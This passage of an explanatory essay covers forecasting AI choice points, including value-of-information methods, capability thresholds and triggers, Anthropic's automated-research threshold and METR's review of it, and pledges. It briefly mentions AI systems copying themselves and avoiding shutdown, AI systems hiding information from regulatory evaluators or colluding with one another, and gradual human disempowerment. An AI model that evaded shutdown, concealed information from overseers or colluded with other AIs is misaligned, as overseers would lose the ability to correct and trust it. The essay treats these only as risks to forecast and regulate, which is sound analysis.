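Other scholars give more weight to the conditions in place before a juncture, such as class alliances and the organisation of the state. They argue that a shared shock sends countries in different directions mainly because the countries already differed. A forecaster needn't settle this dispute, but it affects what she studies. If prior conditions mostly determine the outcome, she can learn a lot today from who depends on AI revenue and which agencies already have powers over AI. If individual choices matter more, she has to study the people likely to be in office when the decision comes, and accept more uncertainty.

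### Interviewing experts to build a tree

A forecaster working alone will tend to list the decisions she already reads about. In *Conditional Trees*, written for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a more systematic way to find candidate decisions. A conditional tree is a diagram of events, with an estimate of how much each one would raise or lower the probability of a final outcome. The outcome they studied was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, defined as a world population below 5,000.

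The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. The interviewee first gave a probability of extinction. The interviewer then asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030, and that would raise the estimate a lot. The interviewee chose the best one, added detail and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it happened. The interviewer and interviewee repeated this process for two later dates, often 2050 and 2070. Anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions won $1,000.

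Most of the raw ideas were too vague to score, so a separate team rewrote them, producing 75 questions in all. For example, a worry about machines taking over administration became a question that would count as a yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country froze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year, kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election, or met one of several similar conditions.

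Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question to produce a rough ranking. The team picked some of the questions, mostly those with high scores, for a survey that allowed about 20 minutes per question. Thirteen of the interview questions received these more careful scores.

### Measuring the value of a question

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn about the final outcome from the answer. Write U for the final outcome and c for the event in question. The value of information is:

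VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

D measures the distance between a new probability p and an old one q. Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and for a yes-or-no outcome it is:

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The most anyone could learn about U is whether it will happen. That information is worth −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), where q is the person's current probability of U. Dividing the value of other information about U by this maximum gives a percentage, which makes comparisons fairer between people with very different starting estimates.

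A simpler measure, the expected shift, is often enough for a first pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and that event X has a 20% chance of happening. Her estimate would rise 16 points to 26% if X happened and fall 4 points to 6% if it didn't, so the expected shift is 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.4 points. An event with a 50% chance of happening that would move her only to 11% or 9% has an expected shift of 1 point.

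| | Event X | Coin-flip event |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 20% | 50% |
| Catastrophe if it happens | 26% | 11% |
| Catastrophe if it doesn't | 6% | 9% |
| Expected shift | 6.4 points | 1 point |
| Share of the maximum value of information | 8.9% | 0.17% |

X is the better question on both measures, although its answer is easier to guess in advance. Its score is about 50 times the other question's on the Kullback–Leibler measure and 6.4 times on the expected shift. The gap is wider on the Kullback–Leibler measure because it gives extra weight to large shifts.

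The figures in each column have to satisfy the law of total probability, as they do for X: 0.2 × 26% + 0.8 × 6% = 10%. If the forecaster had said that X was 50% likely and would raise the risk to 26%, that possibility alone would have contributed 13%, more than her overall estimate of 10%. The superforecasters often made this mistake at first, and the survey software prompted them to revise their answers.

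### What the panel found, and how far to trust it

For comparison, the superforecasters also scored ten of the most popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Nine of the thirteen interview questions scored higher than all ten. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among questions due later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

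| Question | Source | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world responds ineffectively, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems shut many people out of voting, money, housing or work, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| OpenAI says it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | Platforms | 0.28% |
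| Restrictions on computing power | Platforms | 0.13% |

The sites weren't trying to find informative questions, so the comparison mostly shows that people find more of them when they look. It also rests on eight people at most, all of whom thought extinction by AI very unlikely (0.25% on average). Most of the 3.55% for the question about people losing access to voting and money comes from one forecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That answer scores 25% of the maximum, and without it the average would fall to about 0.5%. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

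Eleven concerned experts also took part, but each saw only some of the questions, so each question got four to six answers. The experts' highest-scoring question was whether the world would still lack a demonstrably aligned AGI in 2070. The superforecasters thought the same event would slightly lower the risk, perhaps because they took it to mean nobody had built AGI at all. McCaslin and colleagues note that researchers don't know whether people are any good at conditional forecasts.

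A question can have high value of information without identifying a choice point. The interviewers never asked whether an event would cause extinction or only warn of it, and a million deaths would be a warning rather than a decision. Questions closer to a decision had low value of information for the superforecasters, who thought that an AI race with high American and Chinese spending and little research cooperation would barely change the risk. A forecaster can use the method to collect and rank candidates, but she still has to ask who decides and whether the decision would change the outcome or only reveal something about it.

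### Why near-term questions settle so little

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and eleven were concerned that it might. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Participants read, argued and looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by about 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

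One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or 5%. Near-term economic effects, though often debated in public, were not a strong crux. Sceptics would respond to demonstrations of harmful behaviour or new lethal technologies, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

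Two people can disagree widely just because they give one event different odds. In the earlier example, a forecaster and a colleague differed only over the chance of an agreement, so their estimates would be identical once governments signed or refused. The Institute is therefore too quick to suggest that no single question could have closed much of the gap because, if one existed, the two sides would already disagree less. In this case, though, the small figure of 5% suggests that the two groups disagreed mainly about what happens within each branch and after 2030. Both expected AI to outperform people in nearly all economically important areas by 2100 (90% and 88%), but the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

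They also disagreed about how well society would respond to dangers from AI, which is partly a forecast of collective decisions. A tree that ends in 2030 would leave out most of those decisions. When a forecaster's readers disagree this much, she can give them the same choice points and let each side fill in its own probabilities for the branches.

### Does AI's future branch or drift?

Searching for choice points assumes that they exist. Historians who favour gradual explanations hold that people make choices all the time and that outcomes build up from them. Narayanan and Kapoor take a broadly similar view of AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, at a pace set by many separate organisations.

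Jedlička summarises two papers from 2025 on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose control of their future without any sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues describe AI replacing people in the economy, culture and government until institutions no longer serve human interests. Kasirzadeh describes smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, building on one another until society collapses. If either is right, there may never be a decisive moment. The accumulated changes might suddenly become visible at a tipping point, but Capoccia and Kelemen don't count a tipping point as a critical juncture, because the outcome has been growing more likely all along.

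Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks these stories ignore how people would react. In his reading, their feedback loops only make matters worse, and nobody organises to stop the process. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when farm workers destroyed threshing machines. He expects AI to set "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on it, against people who have lost work or autonomy to it. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths because their institutions differ. He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which people's expectations of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development, possibly before anyone has built it.

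His argument makes passive acceptance look unlikely, but it is weaker on whether resistance would change the result. By his own account, the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and a failed revolt can strengthen the people already in charge. He notes that Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but expect AI-equipped security forces to contain it. He gives no probabilities and allows that events might follow the gradual story for a long time before unrest interrupts them.

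Suppose sixteen small decisions, like the coin-flip event above, each move a 10% risk of catastrophe up or down by one point. If the decisions are independent, many of these movements will cancel out, and the typical total movement, measured as the root of the average squared movement, is about 4 points (the square root of 16). By the same measure, event X moves the risk by 8 points. But if one underlying pressure pushes all sixteen decisions in the same direction, the risk could rise from 10% to 26%, as it would with X.

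The case for drift is therefore strongest where small decisions share a cause, such as competition that puts any firm or country that keeps people in charge at a disadvantage. A forecaster who finds such a cause should ask whether anyone could change it. For example, a law that makes companies liable for their AI systems' decisions could alter thousands of later choices, and a forecaster can identify who would write it. If nobody could change the cause, she should include a branch in which no decisive choice occurs and estimate it from trends.

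### Errors to avoid

A tree with n yes-or-no events has 2ⁿ combinations, so it quickly becomes too large for people to fill in as events are added. Four events make 16 combinations, and ten make 1,024. McCaslin and colleagues asked seven of their superforecasters to estimate all 16 combinations of the four top questions. The group's average probability of extinction was 0.94%, nearly four times the earlier 0.25%, because two people had raised their estimates substantially. Their views may have changed in the months between the surveys or because of the exercise itself. A panel can usually handle at most three or four well-chosen decisions, and a forecaster can merge branches that lead to similar outcomes.

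Another error is to treat a state as a single decision-maker. The question "Will America sign?" leaves out the Senate, which might refuse consent to a treaty the president signs, and the agencies, which might not enforce it. If, for illustration, the chance of signature is 60% and the chance of consent after signature is 40%, a binding treaty is only 24% likely. Capoccia adds that bargaining can produce a result that none of the participants wanted. For example, a president who favours strict limits, legislators who want none and a ministry that wants to exempt domestic firms might settle on a voluntary code. A forecaster who asked only what the country wants would probably not have listed that code as a possible outcome.

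People also forget the choice to do nothing. Governments postpone decisions, and AI companies keep building unless somebody stops them, so inaction may be the most likely branch. It needs its own estimate of the probability of catastrophe. In the example of event X, a forecaster who raised her estimate to 26% if X happens but left it at 10% if it doesn't would have an overall estimate of 13.2%, not the 10% she started with. If X would raise her estimate, its absence must lower it at least slightly. Likewise, if a treaty would lower the risk, each year that governments leave it unsigned should raise her estimate a little, even if nothing else has happened.

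## Using capability thresholds to estimate when a decision falls due

Many decisions on a forecaster's tree have no scheduled date. A company can't hand its research to AI before AI can do research, and a government is unlikely to restrict an ability that no system has yet. To estimate when such a decision will fall due, the forecaster identifies the capability threshold that would force it and projects when AI will cross that threshold.

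The forecaster starts with the decision and identifies an AI ability that would make it hard to postpone. She then defines the ability precisely enough that two people with the same evidence would agree on whether a system has it. To give an example with invented figures, "An AI system breaks into seven of ten unfamiliar test networks without help" is clear enough, while "AI can hack as well as an expert" is too vague. Finally, she estimates when a system will cross the threshold, giving a range of dates and the chance that none does so in the forecast period.

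### How flood planners do it

Planners who manage rivers and coasts have a well-developed version of this method. They don't know how fast the sea will rise over a century, and they can waste a great deal of money by building too early or lose a city by building too late. In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out an approach called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners list the measures they could take and work out each one's tipping point, which here means only the conditions under which the measure would stop meeting its objective.

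The planners then draw a map in which each tipping point is a junction where they can switch to another measure. Some early choices rule out later ones, as when a city builds houses on land that a future barrier would need. The planners also choose signposts, which are quantities to monitor, and triggers, the values of those quantities at which they will act.

A trigger has to come before the tipping point, because a new measure takes time to put in place. In the simplest case:

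trigger value = tipping point − (rate of change × lead time)

Suppose a barrier protects a city until the sea has risen 50 cm, and a replacement takes 15 years to build. If the sea rises 0.5 cm a year, the planners can wait until it has risen 42.5 cm before they start building. If it rises 1 cm a year, they have to start at 35 cm. If they don't know which rate is right, they can decide to start building at 35 cm without agreeing on when the sea will reach that level, which would take 35 years at the fast rate and 70 at the slow one.

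The same approach is attractive for AI because specific dates are among the weakest signals that Sarma and colleagues examined. However, AI companies hold most of the measurements of their own systems, and can change both what they measure and what they build, whereas anyone can read a tide gauge and setting a trigger doesn't affect the sea level.

### Triggers for AI

In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set triggers of this kind for reassessing their plans, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, or AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. If either happened, governments would need to revise the assumptions behind scenarios in which advanced AI is still far off. The review also recommends that governments choose which evidence to act on according to the decision. For example, they should base security measures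 on what AI can do, but can wait for observed effects on jobs before helping workers.

A forecaster can project the software trigger from the time-horizon trend in the first section. If two working weeks (80 hours) count as "several", a trend that starts at 12 hours in February 2026 reaches 80 hours in September 2027 if it doubles every seven months, or in January 2027 if it doubles every four months, the invented pace. But the time horizon measures the length of tasks that an agent completes in only half of its attempts, and a government might reasonably want a higher success rate before it acts.

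The research trigger is harder to apply because "substantially automated" can mean several things. Anthropic has published figures that show how much the wording matters. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company built a prototype index of how much of its research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement).

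| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL3 or higher | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | Over 90% |
| AL4 or higher | Most of a task from a general instruction, while a human supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | The whole job, from finding the problem to putting the solution to use | None |

If AL3 counts as substantial automation, Anthropic has already passed 50%. If the standard is AL4, it was about halfway there in August, and if the standard is AL5, it hadn't started. A forecaster who predicted "half of AI research automated" without choosing a level could later claim to have been right almost whatever happened. She would also have to decide whether one company is enough, since Sarma and colleagues' trigger refers to AI research in general.

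### Projecting Claude's share of research

AL4 is Anthropic's term for the level at which Claude "leads" the work. Anthropic measured the share of work at this level by examining internal records, including Slack messages, and its September post says its own models did the rating. Mint gives the share as under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. We can use these two figures to project when Claude will lead 50% and 90% of the work.

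A straight line from 1% to 26% rises about 4.2 percentage points a month. At that rate, it reaches 50% after another 5.8 months and 90% after 15.4 months.

An S-curve rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, as the adoption of new technologies often does. The usual version, the logistic curve, assumes that the log-odds of the share s grow by the same amount each month:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = a + bt

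Here t is time in months, and a and b are constants that the forecaster fits to the data. The log-odds are −4.60 for a share of 1% and −1.05 for a share of 26%, so b is about 0.59. The curve reaches 50%, where the log-odds are zero, 1.8 months after August, and 90%, where they are 2.20, 5.5 months after August.

| | Straight line | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| Share in November 2026 | 39% | 67% |
| Reaches 50% | Around February 2027 | Around October 2026 |
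| Reaches 90% | Around the end of 2027 | Around February 2027 |
| Share six months before reaching 50% | 25% | 3% |

The last row applies the flood planners' rule. If a government needed six months (an illustrative lead time) to set up oversight before Claude led half of the research, it could have waited until Claude's share reached 25% on the straight line, but would have had to start at 3% on the S-curve, which most people would have thought too small to worry about.

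Two points aren't enough to determine which curve is right, since both curves pass through them exactly, or where growth will stop. An S-curve that levels off at 60%, because people keep the rest of the work for themselves, also fits the two points, but it reaches 50% around November 2026 and never reaches 90%. The dates also depend on the starting figure. "Under 1%" might mean 0.1%, in which case the ordinary S-curve reaches 90% by late November 2026. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, puts the share at 1% in March, which would bring every date forward by weeks or months. The index also measures only how much of the work Claude leads, not how much that work contributes to better models, and the last tenth of the work might contribute more than the first half.

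More data would help, and some probably exists. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chart starts in August 2025, and the company plans to publish its measures regularly. A figure near 39% for November would favour the straight line, while one near 67% would favour the S-curve. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's data to Claude leading the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His projection is closer to the straight line. Evidence from October is another reason not to assume the fastest curve, since Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was still speeding up research mainly by assisting people.

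### Has Anthropic's progress doubled in speed?

METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic provides some of the most useful evidence on thresholds. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

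The 1.9-fold estimate from the first section comes from one part of this evidence, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 with different methods, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the gap, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

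METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes roughly 80% of it to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. But the estimate could be too low if AI takes over more of the research and progress speeds up further.

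Other measures of how much AI is helping give very different numbers.

| Measure | Figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's estimates of their own productivity with AI, October 2026 | 12 times | Informal polls that people answered quickly |
| Code merged per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2021–2024 level | Coding is only part of research |
| Benchmark index, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times the earlier pace | Tests only well-specified tasks |
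| Benchmark index, all developers | 1.4 times the earlier pace | Mixes companies that may have sped up by different amounts |

The numbers can differ this much because they measure different things. A programmer who writes code eight times as fast still waits for experiments to finish, and a company full of faster programmers may still be short of good ideas. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to convert the code figure into a researcher's total output. In every model, coding agents alone more than doubled that output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way the questions were framed.

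AI's abilities are also uneven. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three. The fourth is based on a test called WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI found no acceleration there, but had too little early data to rule it out. Anthropic says Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at judging which goals to pursue. Research could therefore speed up dramatically long before AI crosses a threshold such as "AI can do everything a researcher does". METR similarly criticized Anthropic's earlier report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

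A forecaster can guard against a single misleading test by requiring several measures to agree. Suppose three tests each have an 80% chance of detecting a real crossing and a 20% chance of a false alarm. If their mistakes are independent, requiring at least two to indicate a crossing detects about 90% of real crossings and reduces the false alarm rate to about 10%. Three benchmarks that reward the same kind of short coding task would help much less, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

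Measures can also become less informative over time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top for the tests to distinguish them. METR (2026) had a different problem with its study of how much AI speeds up programmers. Developers knew that the study might bar them from using AI on a task, so some stopped submitting the tasks on which AI would save the most time, which would tend to make the study underestimate the speedup.

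People can do more damage to a measure by manipulating it deliberately. If a law applied once Claude led half of Anthropic's research, managers could have staff give Claude more detailed instructions, which would move tasks from AL4 down to AL3 without changing the work much. A company trying to impress investors might do the reverse. Sarma and colleagues recommend that institutions outside the AI companies maintain test sets that developers can't see and questions that change every month.

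### How Anthropic came to meet its threshold

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic could meet the threshold for automated research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework. The first is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company says it is not close to having. The second is for the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have at the baseline rate. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" this doubling, but AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

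The company's public statements about this threshold changed quickly.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic or METR said |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report: acceleration is below a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Anthropic's share prospectus: the company may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment: this has already happened once, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
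| 5 November | METR: progress is about twice as fast as before, and the threshold may already have been crossed by 15 July |
| 9 November | Document accompanying Claude Mythos 5.2: this model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment: Anthropic has met the threshold |

In the second amendment, which Zinner quotes, Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall pace of progress and its expectations for future models, not on anything it had seen in current ones. This is consistent with the statement about Mythos 5.2, which covers only that model. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, or how much acceleration it expected and when. Zinner found no separate announcement, so a forecaster who followed only the company's news page could have missed the decision.

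The August estimate was closer to the threshold than the public knew. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the risk report gave a central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold. After the October assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra said it looked to her as if Anthropic had crossed it.

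These people disagreed partly because the estimates were very close to the threshold. If we take 1.9 as the median and treat the logarithm of the speedup as normally distributed above it, METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 implies roughly a 40% chance that the benchmark index was improving at more than twice its earlier rate. That figure doesn't account for doubts about whether the index measures the right thing. A forecaster in this position should publish the 40%, because "not yet met" doesn't show how close the company is to the threshold.

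Outsiders were at a further disadvantage because METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic had trained but not released. The company's previous public figure, which left out the newest of these models, was 1.7, and Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the underlying rate had not changed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster. That danger is real, but the redactions also leave the public dependent on the company, or on evaluators it invites in, to learn when it has crossed a threshold.

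A forecaster should therefore separate the date of a crossing from the dates on which the company recognises it, discloses it and acts. If Anthropic did cross its threshold by 15 July, almost four months passed before it declared the threshold met. On 30 November its chief executive, Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that he recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post. He also said the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. He presented the postponement as a voluntary precaution, and the timing alone doesn't show that the threshold caused either the postponement or the 14-day wait.

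Companies can also redefine a threshold as they approach it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures, ASL-4, before reaching the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released a model under the third level without keeping this promise. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old policy, and later that its current policy defined the capabilities that would require ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but noted that the detailed tests for warning signs, which the company had also promised, were still missing.

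Revising a threshold can be sensible, since people learn more about a technology as it develops. A forecaster can allow for this by recording the threshold's exact wording and judging the crossing by that version, even if the threshold is later revised. The chance of a revision needs a separate estimate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company has an 80% chance of crossing a threshold by some date, and a 25% chance of having weakened the rule by the time it does. The chance that it crosses by that date with the original rule still in force is then only 60%.

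### Waiting for evidence or acting on a forecast

Anthropic's case shows the trade-off between observed and forecast triggers. An observed trigger, such as a benchmark score, is easier for outsiders to verify and harder to invoke on a hunch. But it comes late, because benchmark scores can reflect faster progress only after researchers have built the better models. A forecast trigger leaves time to prepare but can cause a false alarm. It also gives the forecaster a lot of discretion, since "expect" could mean a probability of 51% or 95%.

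A simple rule from decision theory helps to choose between them. Let p be the probability that AI will cross the threshold before a response could be ready, C the cost of preparing early, and H the harm that early preparation would prevent. Preparing now is worthwhile on average if

p × H > C, or equivalently p > C / H

If the harm would be five times the cost of preparing, a government should prepare once p exceeds 20%. Waiting to observe the crossing means waiting until p is 100%, which makes sense only when preparing costs about as much as the harm it prevents. Different responses are therefore justified at different probabilities. A 5% chance might be enough for extra monitoring, which costs little, while a pause in training would need a higher one. The rule assumes that early preparation prevents all of H. If it would prevent only part, the forecaster should reduce H accordingly.

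In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes writing forecasts of this kind into regulation. A government agency, or an outside body working for one, would run a set of AI forecasting models, called evaluators, that have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each evaluator would separately estimate the probability of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company carried on as planned. If the probability passed a set level, the regulator would step in, most naturally with a pause and a human audit. Development could resume once the estimated risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period.

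Abaluck wants the questions to be as precise as contracts on a prediction market. In his example, evaluators assume that OpenAI releases a future GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. They estimate the chance that, by June 2029, an incident to which the model substantially contributed kills at least a million people worldwide. Assuming the release avoids the problem in the asteroid example, because an overall estimate would already factor in the possibility that the regulator steps in.

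He finds that the best language models have improved since 2024 on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting skill. They now roughly match the median member of the public but still trail proven superforecasters, and he doesn't claim that AI can already forecast well enough. He would first test the AI evaluators on more frequent events, such as model releases and minor security incidents, and supplement them with human superforecasters until the AI catches up.

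That test would be useful but incomplete, because an evaluator that predicts release dates well might still exaggerate the risk of a pandemic tenfold. Narayanan and Kapoor's calculations show how hard it is to detect such errors when the risks are small. Abaluck also suggests that the headline figure might be the largest of the separate risks, which could make false alarms more likely and also understate the overall risk. If the dashboard tracks ten independent risks and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given month (an illustrative rate), the chance of at least one false alarm that month is 40%. If all ten risks were really 3%, the headline would also be 3%, but the chance of at least one disaster would be 26%.

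Companies and the AI systems under review might hide information from the evaluators. Abaluck proposes heavy civil penalties for concealment, including loss of permission to train or release models, and criminal liability under existing laws against false statements and obstruction. He would use evaluators from several developers, without telling companies which ones, to make collusion between AI systems harder. To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would run on secure machines with no outgoing connection and release only their probabilities, plus sealed explanations for the regulator. Outsiders would then have much the same problem as readers of METR's redacted assessment, because they would see the probabilities without the reasons for them.

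Abaluck does not specify what level of risk should trigger a pause. He thinks a 10% chance of human extinction within a year would clearly be enough, but accepts that a much lower risk might also justify one. The choice is difficult under the rule above because C includes the medical and economic benefits that a pause would delay, and people disagree enormously about the size of H. He also concedes that a high probability of disaster if development continues shows that some action is needed, but not which one. A regulator choosing among a pause, an audit and stricter safeguards would need a separate forecast for each.

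## What stated goals and pledges say about later action

Once a forecaster knows roughly when a decision has to be made, she has to judge what the actors will do. Often they have already publicly announced an aim, with or without a date, which is called a stated goal. For example, OpenAI has given a date for automating its research, six American companies have promised outside audits of their models, and most governments have promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Stated goals are easy to collect, but forecasters can easily misread them.

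### What an announcement can show

A chief executive who announces that her company will automate its research by 2028 may be revealing an intention, because the company has decided to try, or capacity, because she has seen internal results that outsiders haven't. If failure would breach a contract, break a law or damage her reputation, she is also making a commitment that is hard to abandon. She may also be trying to influence investors, recruits, rivals or legislators. All of these can be true of the same announcement. A forecaster who treats it only as a statement of intention will be too confident that the company can deliver, and that it will still want to when circumstances change.

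How much an announcement should move a forecast depends on how often people who won't follow through make the same announcement. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. If the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, then:

odds after the announcement = odds before × P(announces | will act) / P(announces | won't act)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a company would delay a model that failed a safety test. The table uses invented figures to compare two promises to delay, one with no penalty for breaking it and one with a large penalty.

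| | Free promise | Promise with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Would delay, and makes the promise | 90% | 45% |
| Wouldn't delay, but makes the promise | 60% | 5% |
| Chance of delay after the promise | 39% | 79% |
| Chance of delay if the company stays silent | 10% | 20% |

Making the promise without a penalty raises the estimate by only 9 points, but refusing to make it lowers the estimate by 20. When nearly every company signs a pledge that carries no penalty, a forecaster learns more from the few that refuse. Signing a pledge with a penalty is informative because the penalty deters companies that expect to break their word. The penalty may also make a company more likely to keep its promise, which would raise the estimate above 79%.

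### Checking a stated goal

Of the signs that a company means to pursue a stated goal, spending and staffing are the hardest to fake. AI companies' spending on infrastructure shows that they are serious about building more capable systems. Forecasters can judge a safety pledge the same way, by how many people and how much computing power the company has assigned to it.

A record of past deadlines also helps, provided the forecaster compares similar kinds of goals. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to controlling superintelligence, and aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. It disbanded the team assigned to this work in May 2024. That history is a reason to doubt OpenAI's safety goals, but a much weaker reason to doubt its capability goals, which investors pay it to reach.

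Enforcing a pledge requires someone who can both see a breach and punish it. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, campaigners asked President Trump to release the voluntary framework for federal reviews of frontier models. While the framework stayed confidential, outsiders couldn't tell whether a company was following it.

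A pledge is also weaker evidence of later action when the speaker gains from announcing it. Seven technology companies signed a non-binding White House pledge to cover their data centres' energy needs without shifting the cost to consumers. Trump said at the time that data centres "need some PR help", according to BingX's *US Tech Giants Sign White House "Ratepayer Protection" Pledge*. Such a motive raises the 60% in the table above, the share of companies that would promise whether or not they meant it, though it doesn't make the promise false.

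### How energy forecasters separate promises from policy

Energy and climate forecasters have worked on this problem for much longer. The International Energy Agency (IEA) distinguishes its scenarios by how much of what governments say they include. Its current-policies scenario includes only existing laws and measures. Its stated-policies scenario adds the plans governments have announced that the agency considers likely to go ahead, as Carbon Brief's *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030* explains. An announced-pledges scenario assumed that governments would meet their climate commitments. The net-zero scenario starts from a goal for 2050 and maps a path to it. The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) calls the current-policies and stated-policies scenarios "exploratory", because they start from present conditions and follow them forward, and the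 net-zero scenario "normative".

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) makes a similar distinction in its yearly *Emissions Gap Report*. The table shows the warming by 2100 that the IEA and UNEP projected in 2026. The IEA figures come from Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026) and the UNEP figures from Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

| What governments do | IEA | UNEP |
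|---|---|---|
| Keep to current policies | 2.9°C | 2.8°C |
| Also carry out plans judged likely | 2.5°C | – |
| Meet their climate pledges, then make similar efforts | – | 2.6°C |
| Also meet their net-zero targets | – | 2.1°C |
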